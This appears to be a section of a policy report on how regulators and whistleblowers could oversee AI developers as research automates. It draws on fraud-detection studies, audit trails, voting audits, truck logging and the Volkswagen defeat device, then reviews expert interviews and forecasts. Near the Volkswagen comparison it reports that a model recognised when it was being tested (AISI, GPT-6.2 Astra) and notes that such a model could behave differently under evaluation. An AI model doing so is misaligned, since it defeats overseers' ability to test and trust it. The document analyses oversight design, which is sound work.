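Workers who can't stop a company may still be able to expose it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied how the public learned of 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. The cases came from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, excluding suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had revealed the alleged fraud. The company's own management or board had done so in 64 cases. Employees revealed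 17% of the other 152, more than any other group.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which staff, managers or owners defrauded their own organisation. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered about 24% of all cases. Some of the anonymous tips presumably came from employees as well.

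| Who uncovered the fraud | Dyck and colleagues: share of the 152 frauds that management did not reveal | ACFE: share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | About 24% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 15% internal, at most 5% external |
| Regulators or police | 13% industry regulators, 7% the stock-market regulator | At most 5% |
| Press | 13% | No separate category |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | No separate category |

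Dyck and colleagues' 17% is a better guide than the ACFE's 24% to what outsiders would learn from an AI company's staff. The companies they studied had allegedly deceived people outside, as an AI developer would if it hid a dangerous model. In the ACFE cases, the organisation was the victim and usually wanted to know about the fraud. Employees who didn't use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor, and the media heard about only 1% of cases, so most of the 24% is internal oversight.

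The 17% figure depends on judgement, though. In a 2007 draft of the same study, employees' share was 19% and auditors' was 14%. For Enron, Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the whistleblower, because the newspaper's story came first. They also acknowledge that employees may have secretly tipped off some of those credited. The true share is therefore probably higher than 17%, although including the cases that management revealed in the total would lower the 17% to about 12%.

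Employees did well because they came across the evidence at work, while a short seller or a lawyer had to go looking for it. Dyck and colleagues estimate that people without inside access were 15 percentage points less likely to reveal a fraud. This disadvantage disappeared when they gave more weight to the biggest frauds, where the press did much better and accounted for 24%. Outsiders will apparently investigate if the story is big enough, but many problems at an AI company would not look like a big story until somebody had explained them.

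### Rewards and protection

The strongest evidence that money encourages employees to come forward is from American health care. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. The government pays a large part of the country's medical bills, so many health care frauds qualify. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. The difference remained when they allowed for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was. Successful claimants received an average of $46.7 million each, and the study found no sign that rewards had produced more frivolous lawsuits. It contains only 27 employee whistleblowers in total, so the health care figure must depend on a handful of people.

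Legal protection seems to have had less effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened whistleblowers' protection against dismissal and required listed companies to let staff report accounting concerns anonymously. After it passed, employees' share of revelations fell from 18% to 13%. Most of that fall may be due to the rise in auditors' share from 6% to 24%, which would have reduced employees' share to about 14.5% even if employees had reported just as often as before. The fall is therefore weak evidence that protection failed, though the figures give no sign that it helped.

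Protecting a whistleblower's job might not be enough, because a law that gives someone her job back can't make her colleagues speak to her or keep a bankrupt company open. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Many had to move to another industry, and often to another town.

ACFE's comparisons are less informative about rewards. Only 14% of the victim organisations offered rewards for tips, and their median loss was 7% lower than the others', the smallest difference for any of the eighteen anti-fraud measures in the survey. Frauds against them lasted eight months instead of twelve. A company's reward for a tip is presumably tiny, though, compared with a payment under the False Claims Act. At organisations with a hotline, frauds lasted twelve months instead of seventeen and losses were a third lower,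 but these organisations probably differ from the rest in other ways.

On ACFE's figures, fraud training made employees about 20% more likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud. ACFE claims that trained employees were more than twice as likely to do so, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had training and 29% did not. But 67% of the organisations trained their employees, so most whistleblowers would have had training even if it made no difference.

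Auditors have weak incentives too. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out in some other way. They also gained no significant new business. Any plan that relies on auditors whom AI developers choose and can dismiss could have the same problem.

### From thousands of insiders to dozens

The two fraud studies record who first revealed the frauds that came to light, but they don't measure how the chance of exposure changes with the number of people who know. If employees had revealed nothing, others would have later caught some of the 17% of frauds that employees revealed first. But journalists and regulators would have missed some of the frauds they revealed with employees' help. The share of these frauds hidden from outsiders could therefore have been smaller or larger than 17%. Only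 the reporting formulas give a direct estimate of how the chance of exposure changes as staff shrinks, and they rely on guessed probabilities.

Under near-automation, leaders would make up much of a developer's remaining staff. In ACFE's data, frauds by owners and executives took the longest to detect and had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. Organisations with fewer than 100 employees were also much less likely than larger ones to have a hotline (24%, compared with 85%) or an internal audit department (38%, compared with 92%). ACFE attributes this to a lack of resources, a problem that a developer worth billions would not have. But a hotline would still offer little anonymity at a company with, say, forty employees.

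One advantage of a small staff is that each employee may see more of what executives do. Dyck and colleagues found that employees were more likely to expose fraud in industries with fewer layers of management, perhaps for this reason. Forty people who work directly with a chief executive might each know more than a typical engineer among four thousand. Outsiders would then lose less information about wrongdoing than the fall in headcount implies, unless the forty had to prove their loyalty to get their jobs.

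Insiders also matter more at AI companies than at the companies in these studies. Financial fraud eventually leaves a shortfall in the accounts, and people with money at stake search for it. Short sellers and analysts together revealed over a quarter of the frauds that management didn't reveal, but they have little reason to look for a secret loyalty, and they mostly follow publicly traded companies. Customers and suppliers provided almost a third of the tips in ACFE's survey, but a model that a developer uses only internally has no customers.

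Optimists answer that AI auditors could take over from the missing people. Organisations that actively monitored their data had median losses 53% lower than those that didn't, and their frauds lasted nine months instead of sixteen. Yet at most 5% of frauds were first detected by automated monitoring, although about half of the organisations used it. Those systems were probably much cruder than current AI, and OpenAI's search of its own logs has since found a breach that people had missed. But tips from people were still by far the most common way of discovering fraud in cases investigated as recently as September 2025.

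With so few insiders, a government could afford to offer each of them a very large reward, since it would pay only if someone came forward with good evidence. A payment as large as those in the health care cases might match even the value of a senior researcher's shares. Funding the rewards would be difficult, however, because the False Claims Act pays whistleblowers out of what the government recovers, and a developer that hides a dangerous model may not have taken any money that the government could claim back.

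## How regulators oversee industries that have already automated

Employees are hard to replace as witnesses, but regulators in several industries have had to manage with fewer of them as machines took over trading shares, counting votes, keeping truckers' logbooks and controlling car engines. The same questions apply to each case: which work went to machines, who stopped watching it, what records the machines left, who could read those records, and whether outsiders learned the truth.

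### The flash crash

American shares used to trade on exchange floors, where dealers called specialists matched buyers with sellers and nearby brokers could see who was trading. Their presence did not keep trading honest. In 2004 five specialist firms on the New York Stock Exchange paid about $240 million to settle charges that they had traded ahead of their own customers. But regulators could question the people who had been on the floor. By 2010 computer programs did most of the trading, and nobody watched individual orders.

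On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell about 5% in five minutes and then recovered. More than 300 shares and funds lost over 60% of their price, and some that had cost $30 or more sold for a penny. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, described the event in the Federal Register (2012).

The programs had left a record of nearly every order, but dozens of exchanges and brokers held those records in different formats. To find out whether buyers had vanished before prices fell, SEC staff needed to rebuild the order books, the lists of all offers to buy and sell at each price. They could not reliably remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. After nearly five months, they had combined more than 5.3 billion records from four exchanges, covering an estimated 90% of the day's activity. The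 futures regulator finished a second-by-second analysis of the main share-index future by early July, because it could get that contract's complete order book. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, told The Fiscal Times that being unable to reconstruct trading easily was "not acceptable to me".

The two regulators published their joint findings on 1 October. *Crash Cart*, a statement by one of the futures regulator's commissioners (Chilton, 2010), described the trigger as one firm's program selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion, into a nervous market. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the same futures market that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel. Economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. The futures regulator had held the complete order book since 2010, but it missed the pattern until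 another trader spotted it in market data and tipped the regulator off.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC's remedy was the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in American shares and share options. When the SEC (2012) announced the rule, it gave the exchanges 270 days to submit a plan. Once it approved the plan, exchanges would have a year to start reporting, most brokers two years and the smallest brokers up to three. On that schedule, the trail could have been complete by about 2017. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the commission did not approve the plan until November 2016, and the exchanges reported that the trail was fully working in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

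The SEC had also scaled the trail back before anyone built it. Its first proposal required firms to report orders as they happened, but the final rule let them wait until 8 a.m. the next trading day, so regulators can use the trail to explain a crash but not to stop one. The trail also leaves out the futures market, where the 2010 crash began.

In 2016 the SEC expected the trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' original budget for 2025 was over $248 million, more than four times as much. Much of the difference comes from the growth of automated trading. The plan was based on about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the trail received 154 trillion in 2024. If the two counts are comparable, better technology cut the cost of a million records from about $3.80 to $1.60, while the number of records grew more than tenfold.

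The exchanges and brokers have fought over who should pay for the audit trail. A federal appeals court threw out the funding rules in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The replacement splits the cost of each trade evenly among the exchange and the two brokers, and the industry has challenged that in court too. Meanwhile, the SEC has been cutting the audit trail's costs. Its 2026 budget is about $156 million, and RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) reports that the exchanges may now delete data more than three years old. Authorities took almost five years to charge Sarao, and in a case that slow, the evidence could be gone unless investigators had copied it in time.

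The trail also no longer contains customers' names. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's orders across brokers, but since January 2026 they have had to ask the brokers who the customer is. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the American Securities Association, an industry group, had called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The group had an interest in lower costs, but its worry is reasonable, and a lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data made it more so.

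On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the trail and fund it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that control would pass from 29 exchanges and associations to the commission, and that the public has until 25 January 2027 to comment. This would end an arrangement in which the overseen parties built, ran and budgeted for the tool used to oversee them, but it would also let a hostile Congress cut the trail's funding. The same proposal requires most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks could then differ by a tenth of a second, long enough for programs to place and cancel many orders, so investigators may still struggle to tell which firm acted first.

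Despite these troubles, regulators can now trace an order across markets from start to finish, which they couldn't do in 2010. Automation eventually gave them a better view of trading than they had on the old trading floor, but only after a decade and a half of regulation and lawsuits.

### Voting machines without paper

After the disputed American presidential election of 2000, Congress paid states to replace their punch-card voting equipment. Many bought touchscreen machines that recorded votes only in electronic memory. People no longer handled ballots, and party observers could watch only a screen. The machines kept detailed logs, but the software that might have gone wrong also wrote those logs.

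In 2004 a voting machine in Carteret County, North Carolina, ran out of memory and lost more than 4,400 votes, which nobody could recover. One statewide race was decided by a smaller margin than that. Two years later, about 18,000 people who voted by machine in Sarasota County, Florida, had no recorded vote for Congress, in a race decided by 369 votes. A recount could only repeat the totals the machines had already reported. Federal investigators found no fault in the machines, and a confusing screen layout may well have caused the missing votes. But the losing side had no reason to accept that explanation, because the only evidence came from the machines themselves.

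The computer scientists Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed a standard for voting systems called software independence. A system meets it if an undetected fault in the software can't cause an undetectable change in the result. Paper ballots that voters have checked are enough to meet the standard, even if the software is imperfect and nobody inspects the code, as long as somebody later compares the paper with the machine's count.

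That comparison can be cheap. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, and count every ballot by hand if they never get it. Suppose machines report that Alice beat Bob by 60,000 votes to 40,000. The auditors first set a risk limit, the highest chance they will accept of confirming a wrong winner, at 5%. They then keep a running score, which starts at 1:

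- each ballot for Alice multiplies the score by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2
- each ballot for Bob multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8
- the audit ends when the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20

If the first 150 ballots include 90 for Alice and 60 for Bob, the score is:

1.2^90 × 0.8^60 ≈ 20.5

The auditors can stop after reading 150 of the 100,000 ballots. If the sample had split 80 to 70, the score would be about 0.36, and they would have to draw more ballots.

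The rule works because the score is unlikely to reach 20 when the machines are wrong. If the race was really a tie, the next ballot is as likely to multiply the score by 1.2 as by 0.8, so on average the score stays the same. A positive score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If Alice actually lost, the score tends to shrink, and the chance is even smaller.

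The auditors would need about as many ballots in an election ten times the size, because the number depends on the margin. If Alice had won by 51% to 49%, they would need about 15,000 ballots on average. They can reduce that to roughly 300 if the machines keep a separate record of each ballot, the auditors can match every record to its piece of paper, and they find no errors. But officials must finalize those records before anyone knows which ballots the auditors will draw. Colorado, which ran the first regular statewide audits of this kind in 2017, chooses its sample by rolling dice in public. An auditor could sample AI agents' logs the same way if the developer had already deposited cryptographic hashes of the logs with a regulator.

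Georgia used paperless voting machines for nearly two decades before it switched to printed ballots in 2020. The presidential margin there that November was so small that auditing a sample would have meant checking roughly a million ballots, so officials counted all five million by hand. They found several thousand ballots that some counties had failed to count, but the winner did not change. Most American voters now cast votes that leave a paper record.

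Printed ballots help catch machine errors only if voters check them. When researchers at the University of Michigan ran a mock election with machines that secretly changed one choice on each printed ballot, only about 7% of voters told a poll worker.

### Trucks that log their drivers' hours

American truck drivers must rest after a set number of hours at the wheel. For decades they logged their hours on paper, which was easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all of them have needed an electronic device that records when the truck is moving. This automated only the record-keeping, while the drivers and roadside inspectors stayed, so the case comes close to isolating the effect of better records.

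*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested whether the mandated monitoring devices made the roads safer. The study used four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Eight of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate hardly affected them. The study compared the change at small companies with the change at these eight, so that anything affecting all trucks equally, such as bad weather, would cancel out.

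Drivers obeyed the hours rules much more often. Companies with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of those rules but 26% more for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. According to the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, accidents rose by 11.6% among independent drivers who own their trucks and by 9% at companies with two to twenty trucks. The government had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes a year.

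Scott and colleagues think this was what criminologists call *offense displacement*. Many drivers earn more by covering more miles. A driver who can no longer drive an extra hour and hide it in the logbook can still drive faster. The devices made the extra hours visible but didn't change the reason for driving them, so drivers apparently switched to speeding, which is more strongly linked to fatal crashes than tiredness is.

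The rise in accidents is less certain than the change in violations. Strict enforcement began only in April 2018, so the data cover five months of it. American freight was also booming that year, and if small companies responded by driving more miles than large ones, they would have had more accidents even without the devices. Scott and colleagues conclude only that crashes at small firms did not fall relative to large firms and may have increased, which is still a disappointing result for a rule meant to prevent crashes.

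An AI developer could respond to monitoring similarly. If a regulator tracked the share of changes to the training process that a person had reviewed, the company could bundle fifty changes into one and have someone review that. The reviewed share would rise even though people understood less. A regulator who tracks one number therefore also needs to measure the harm that tracking it is meant to prevent, as Scott and colleagues did with crashes.

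### Volkswagen's test-passing engines

Software has controlled car engines for decades. A mechanic could once see how an engine was set up, but only the manufacturer and its suppliers could read the code that replaced those settings. American regulators judged diesel cars mainly by a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. Manufacturers ran most of these tests themselves, and the government repeated some of them.

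From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could detect when a car was undergoing a government emissions test. It used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to about 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. Volkswagen eventually acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

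Volkswagen admitted in the statement of facts accompanying its 2017 guilty plea that employees had designed the software in 2006 because they could not make the engine meet American emissions limits in any other way the company would accept. When some engineers objected, a supervisor told them to continue and not to get caught. As the investigation advanced, about forty employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted documents.

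For nine years, none of the people who knew told the public. If forty people knew, the highest leak rate that Grimes estimated from past conspiracies implies only about an 8% chance of exposure in that time. A determined company can apparently keep a secret of this size even with a large workforce, as long as few employees understand what the code does.

Outsiders exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to show European regulators that diesels could be clean, and it expected diesels sold in America to demonstrate this. It hired a small team at West Virginia University to fit portable instruments to three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads, one of them from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The work cost less than $100,000. In 2014 the team reported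 that one Volkswagen had exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly met it. Both Volkswagens had passed when California's regulator tested them in its laboratory.

The software could recognize the test, so it could deceive even honest examiners in the government's own laboratory. Regulators also had little chance of finding the trick by reading the code. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency opposed a copyright exemption that would have let independent researchers examine car software, because it feared that owners would tamper with their engines.

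Even after outsiders had measured the problem, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions for more than a year, and it recalled cars for a repair that didn't work. In Europe, the European Commission's own researchers had reported as early as 2011 that diesels polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and little had happened. American regulators, however, threatened not to approve Volkswagen's 2016 models for sale. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee told a Californian official about the software, against his superiors' instructions, and the company formally admitted it two weeks later. An insider did speak up, but only after outsiders had measured the problem and regulators had put pressure on his employer. The European Union has since added a road test with portable instruments to its approval of new cars.

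### What the successful cases had in common

The table sets out who controlled the evidence in each case and whether anyone could check it against something else.

| Case | Could the overseen party distort the evidence unnoticed? | Who could read or test it? | Was there an independent check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading in 2010 | Partly | Regulators, on request | Records at other firms, but hard to match | Nearly five months to explain a crash |
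| Share trading with the audit trail | With more difficulty | Regulators, directly | Each firm's records against the others' | Better view, late and expensive |
| Paperless voting | Yes | Officials and manufacturers | None | Disputes nobody could settle |
| Paper ballots with audits | Hard, if voters check them and officials guard them | Officials, with observers | Paper against machine | Errors found, winners confirmed |
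| Truckers' hours | With difficulty | Inspectors and employers | Inspections and crash data | Hours rules obeyed, no fall in crashes |
| Volkswagen in the laboratory | Yes | Regulators | None that the software couldn't recognise | Years of successful cheating |
| Volkswagen on the road | No | Anyone with a car and instruments | The exhaust itself | Exposure |

Oversight improved when outsiders could compare a machine's records with evidence that its owner did not control, such as paper ballots or exhaust gas. The volume of records made little difference. Trading firms had billions of them in 2010, and paperless voting machines also kept logs. By that standard, the most valuable machine records at an AI developer would be those that someone else can check, for example against the data centre's power meters.

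The comparison also has to be hard to anticipate. Colorado's officials don't know which ballots the dice will select, and Volkswagen's software didn't detect that a car on the road to Seattle was being tested. Truck drivers, by contrast, knew exactly what the device did and didn't record.

A legal right to read the records helps, but using it can be slow. The SEC could always demand data from brokers, but complete answers took days or weeks. The audit trail was worth building partly because it made most of these requests unnecessary. Regulators also need money for as long as the industry keeps growing. Pressure to delete data from the audit trail came just as the number of orders reached new highs. The road tests were far cheaper, but a charity had to commission them. The Environmental Protection Agency had similar instruments and used them mainly on heavy trucks.

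Finally, someone must be able to impose consequences. Volkswagen ignored a scientific report but responded when it stood to lose a year's sales. In an audited election, the rules determine when the audit leads to a full count, so the count doesn't depend on an official being willing to order it. These powers may matter more than better records, because a company that expects no consequences can dispute what the records show.

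### Where each comparison fails

Share trading has thousands of participants whose records can be checked against one another. If one broker reports sending an order and another reports receiving nothing, a regulator can see that something is wrong. An AI developer runs both the agent that sends a message and the agent that receives it, so it could alter both copies. Orders are also simple records of a price, a quantity and a time, whereas an auditor of AI research would have to interpret an agent's reasons for changing a dataset. Finally, exchanges could cancel thousands of the most absurd trades after the flash crash, but nobody can cancel the release of a dangerous model once others have copied it.

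Election auditors answer a question that everyone agreed on beforehand, using a complete, countable set of ballots. AI production has no such set, and a random sample would probably miss a single planted dataset. Rivals in an election also have a strong motive to watch the count and a legal right to be present. An AI developer's competitors have the motive, but no developer would let them in.

In the trucking study, economists could detect that drivers had switched from one offence to another because they had thousands of small carriers to compare with a group of large ones. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and they differ in so many ways that no one could separate the effect of a new rule from the effects of other changes that year. Lawmakers also knew roughly what a safe driver does, but they have no agreed equivalent of a daily limit on driving hours for automated research.

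The Volkswagen case is the most encouraging for outsiders, because anyone could buy or rent one of the cars, but it is also the hardest to repeat. The equivalent for AI is a released model, and outsiders cannot obtain a model that its developer uses only internally unless the company agrees or the law requires it. A model can also recognise a test without a dishonest engineer designing it to, as AISI found with GPT-6.2 Astra. At Volkswagen, dozens of people knew that the cars behaved differently during tests, and one of them finally told a regulator. If a model learned to do the same during training, possibly no one at the company would know.

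## What AI researchers expect, from interviews and workshops

AI researchers have opinions about whether AI developers will release their best research models and how many people will keep working on AI production, neither of which can be learned from older industries. Some of these researchers will help make those decisions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each.

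Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to be interviewed. Seven of the 25 had written papers on AI-assisted research or self-improving AI, eight came from conference workshops on related topics, and ten came through professional contacts and other interviewees' recommendations. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Field and colleagues looked for people who disagreed with one another, but people willing to spend an hour discussing automated research probably take it more seriously than those who ignored the invitation.

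According to the paper's abstract, 20 of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Bodkin and colleagues count only 14 in the paper's chart who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. Most of the worry was about speed. Eighteen people said that automated research would make other risks worse, and 17 feared that regulation and human understanding would fall behind. Six raised concentration of power, although the abstract lists it among the most frequent concerns. They worried about one company or country pulling permanently ahead of the rest, which is a different danger from a few executives escaping the control of their staff. A professor came closer to the pessimists' argument, expecting people to become the bottleneck in research, after which "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

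### Whether developers would keep their best research models

Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer about what developers would do with models that can speed up AI research, ten expected internal deployment only, four expected public release, and six expected a mixture or thought it would depend on the company. The abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves. Adding the six to the ten still gives only 16, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The paper's first author worked out the themes alone, and Claude sorted people into the categories for the charts, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. Even if these 20 people had been a random sample of researchers, the true share expecting internal deployment only could plausibly be between 27% and 73%.

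Twelve people gave the reason that releasing such a model would help competitors. Ten pointed out that chips serving customers can't run experiments, and a former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. In his later article on the interviews, Field describes a possible "incentive flip", when a model becomes worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product.

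Researchers also expected some pressures against secrecy. Ten thought that developers would need revenue or have to impress investors. Seven expected governments to intervene, and one company researcher said that "the FBI would raid them". Three doubted that developers could keep their advantages secret for long, partly because employees change jobs. Near-automation would weaken the last two pressures, because governments can act only on models they know about, and employees can take to a rival only the secrets they know.

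So far, developers have mostly delayed release rather than refused it. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the companies used internally before releasing them to the public. Interviewers asked people to predict something more extreme, and events haven't yet tested that prediction.

### Company and university researchers

Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. University researchers were more divided, and several thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Of the 21 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected existing trends to be enough. Every interviewee from a frontier developer reported regularly discussing self-improving AI with colleagues, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers thought about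 the problem, and another said that raising it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

The interviewees offered several explanations for why company researchers expect faster progress than academics do. Company staff have watched unreleased models beat expectations, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies profit from exaggeration. Academics have seen many promises about AI fail, and their profession rewards criticism. The jump in automation that Anthropic reported in 2026 fits the company researchers' expectations better, though it doesn't show that runaway progress will follow. The jump also makes all of the interviewees' answers somewhat out of date. Field lists milestones that interviewees named and that AI has since passed, such as matching top human performance at the International Mathematical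 Olympiad.

A government that wants to check an AI developer's claims needs experts who don't work for one, and universities are an obvious place to find them. If few academics have thought about automated AI research, officials will depend more on the developers' own staff to explain it.

### How far automation could go

CSET held a closed, day-and-a-half workshop on this question in July 2025 and published its report in January 2026. Participants came from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. They included Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence, and Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will arrive slowly.

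Most participants expected frontier developers to use AI more and more in their own research, and there was broad consensus that runaway progress was possible and worth preparing for. They disagreed widely about how likely it was. CSET describes four ways automation could go, including the expanding-pie model, in which people keep finding new work that AI can't do:

- In an *explosion*, AI does a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and human involvement falls towards zero.
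- In a *fizzle*, AI also takes over more and more of the work, but improvements become too hard to find and capabilities level off.
- Under *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer science, the tasks that AI can't do limit the whole process. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast.

People would stay closely involved in the Amdahl's law and expanding pie scenarios. The fizzle scenario is unusual because outsiders could lose most of the insiders they rely on even if AI progress didn't speed up much. Regulators would then have more time to build replacements for those insiders, but less reason to feel they had to.

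CSET doubts that evidence can settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away results that seem to contradict it. When the workshop met, leading models still struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could call this a sign of limited intelligence, while someone expecting explosive progress could blame poor software tools and predict rapid improvement once they were fixed. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, sceptics can answer that the easy tasks were automated first. The jump in Anthropic's own figures during 2026 can be disputed in the same way. The hardest tasks to automate, such as choosing a research direction, may also show little progress until shortly before full automation, so outsiders who wait for clear evidence could have very little time to act.

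Participants also disagreed about whether an AI system that can do AI research would be good at much else. It might need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, to learn each new field. Society would then have some time to respond after a developer automated its research and before the largest effects outside the company, but only if outsiders knew about the automation.

### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

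In August 2025 METR published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of prediction on other subjects, estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a developer doubles the computing power and halves the amount its algorithms need for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold.

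The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. When they were asked to imagine that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. This is more hopeful than CSET's conclusion, since a single observation would remove most of the disagreement about speed. However, people may not change their minds as readily as they predict, especially if they can argue about whether the projects were realistic.

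Even if the experts and superforecasters had agreed about speed, they would still have disagreed about its consequences. METR asked them how likely four extreme events were, including a doubling of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of Covid. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap didn't close even when they imagined a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Demand for oversight rises with the stakes, so the two groups would probably disagree greatly about how much oversight a fast-moving developer needs.

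METR calls the results only suggestive. Some participants understood the questions differently, and only five of the eight experts had a relevant advanced degree or machine-learning research experience. Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's late-2025 survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

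METR didn't ask about oversight, but a threefold acceleration would affect it directly. If a developer kept a model internal for six months, outsiders would fall behind by as much as eighteen months of progress at the old rate, so a delay that seems harmless today could hide a very large advance.

### Fixed limits or more information

Field and colleagues also asked about "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Opinion was split, and even supporters saw problems. A precise threshold, such as a test score, is easy to apply but may have little to do with the real danger, while a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. A company researcher expected it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules. Others worried that a limit set too early would block useful work and one set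 too late would be useless. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", presumably because a simple rule leaves less room for excuses.

Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits. According to the abstract, almost all favoured transparency, and Field later wrote that all of them wanted the government and public to know more. These statements are consistent, because a person can want both transparency and fixed limits. But the standard questions covered ways to reduce the risks in general and did not mention transparency, so it is hard to tell how strongly most people felt about it. The most common proposals were compulsory reporting on research automation, more visibility into internal deployment, and keeping meaningful human oversight.

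CSET's participants generally wanted more transparency too, but disagreed about whether it should be compulsory and how much should be public. Some who had worked in government praised developers' willingness to share information informally, and CSET warns that strict requirements could give company lawyers more say over what officials hear. That would be a drawback, but the public learns little from informal sharing. Such sharing also depends on officials knowing someone at the company who understands the work, and near-automation would leave fewer people who do.

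### Surveys about power and whistleblowing

Chan and colleagues suggest that automation could put control of AI development in fewer hands and weaken societal oversight. No published survey through 2026 appears to include a direct question about whether experts agree. Many surveys cover the speed of AI progress instead. For example, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes forecasts of when AI will reliably complete eight-hour software tasks.

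Some surveys do cover power in society at large. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts put centralisation of power among the five most severe and gave it more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years, even with practical precautions. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in mid-2024 for their greatest worry. Only 3.9% of the answers concerned concentration of power. The two results don't conflict, because people can consider a risk severe without worrying about it most.

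*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that almost 70% of the 350 foreign policy experts surveyed thought frontier developers would be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from mid-2026, the median expert saw an even chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction might not affect the developer's internal use of the model.

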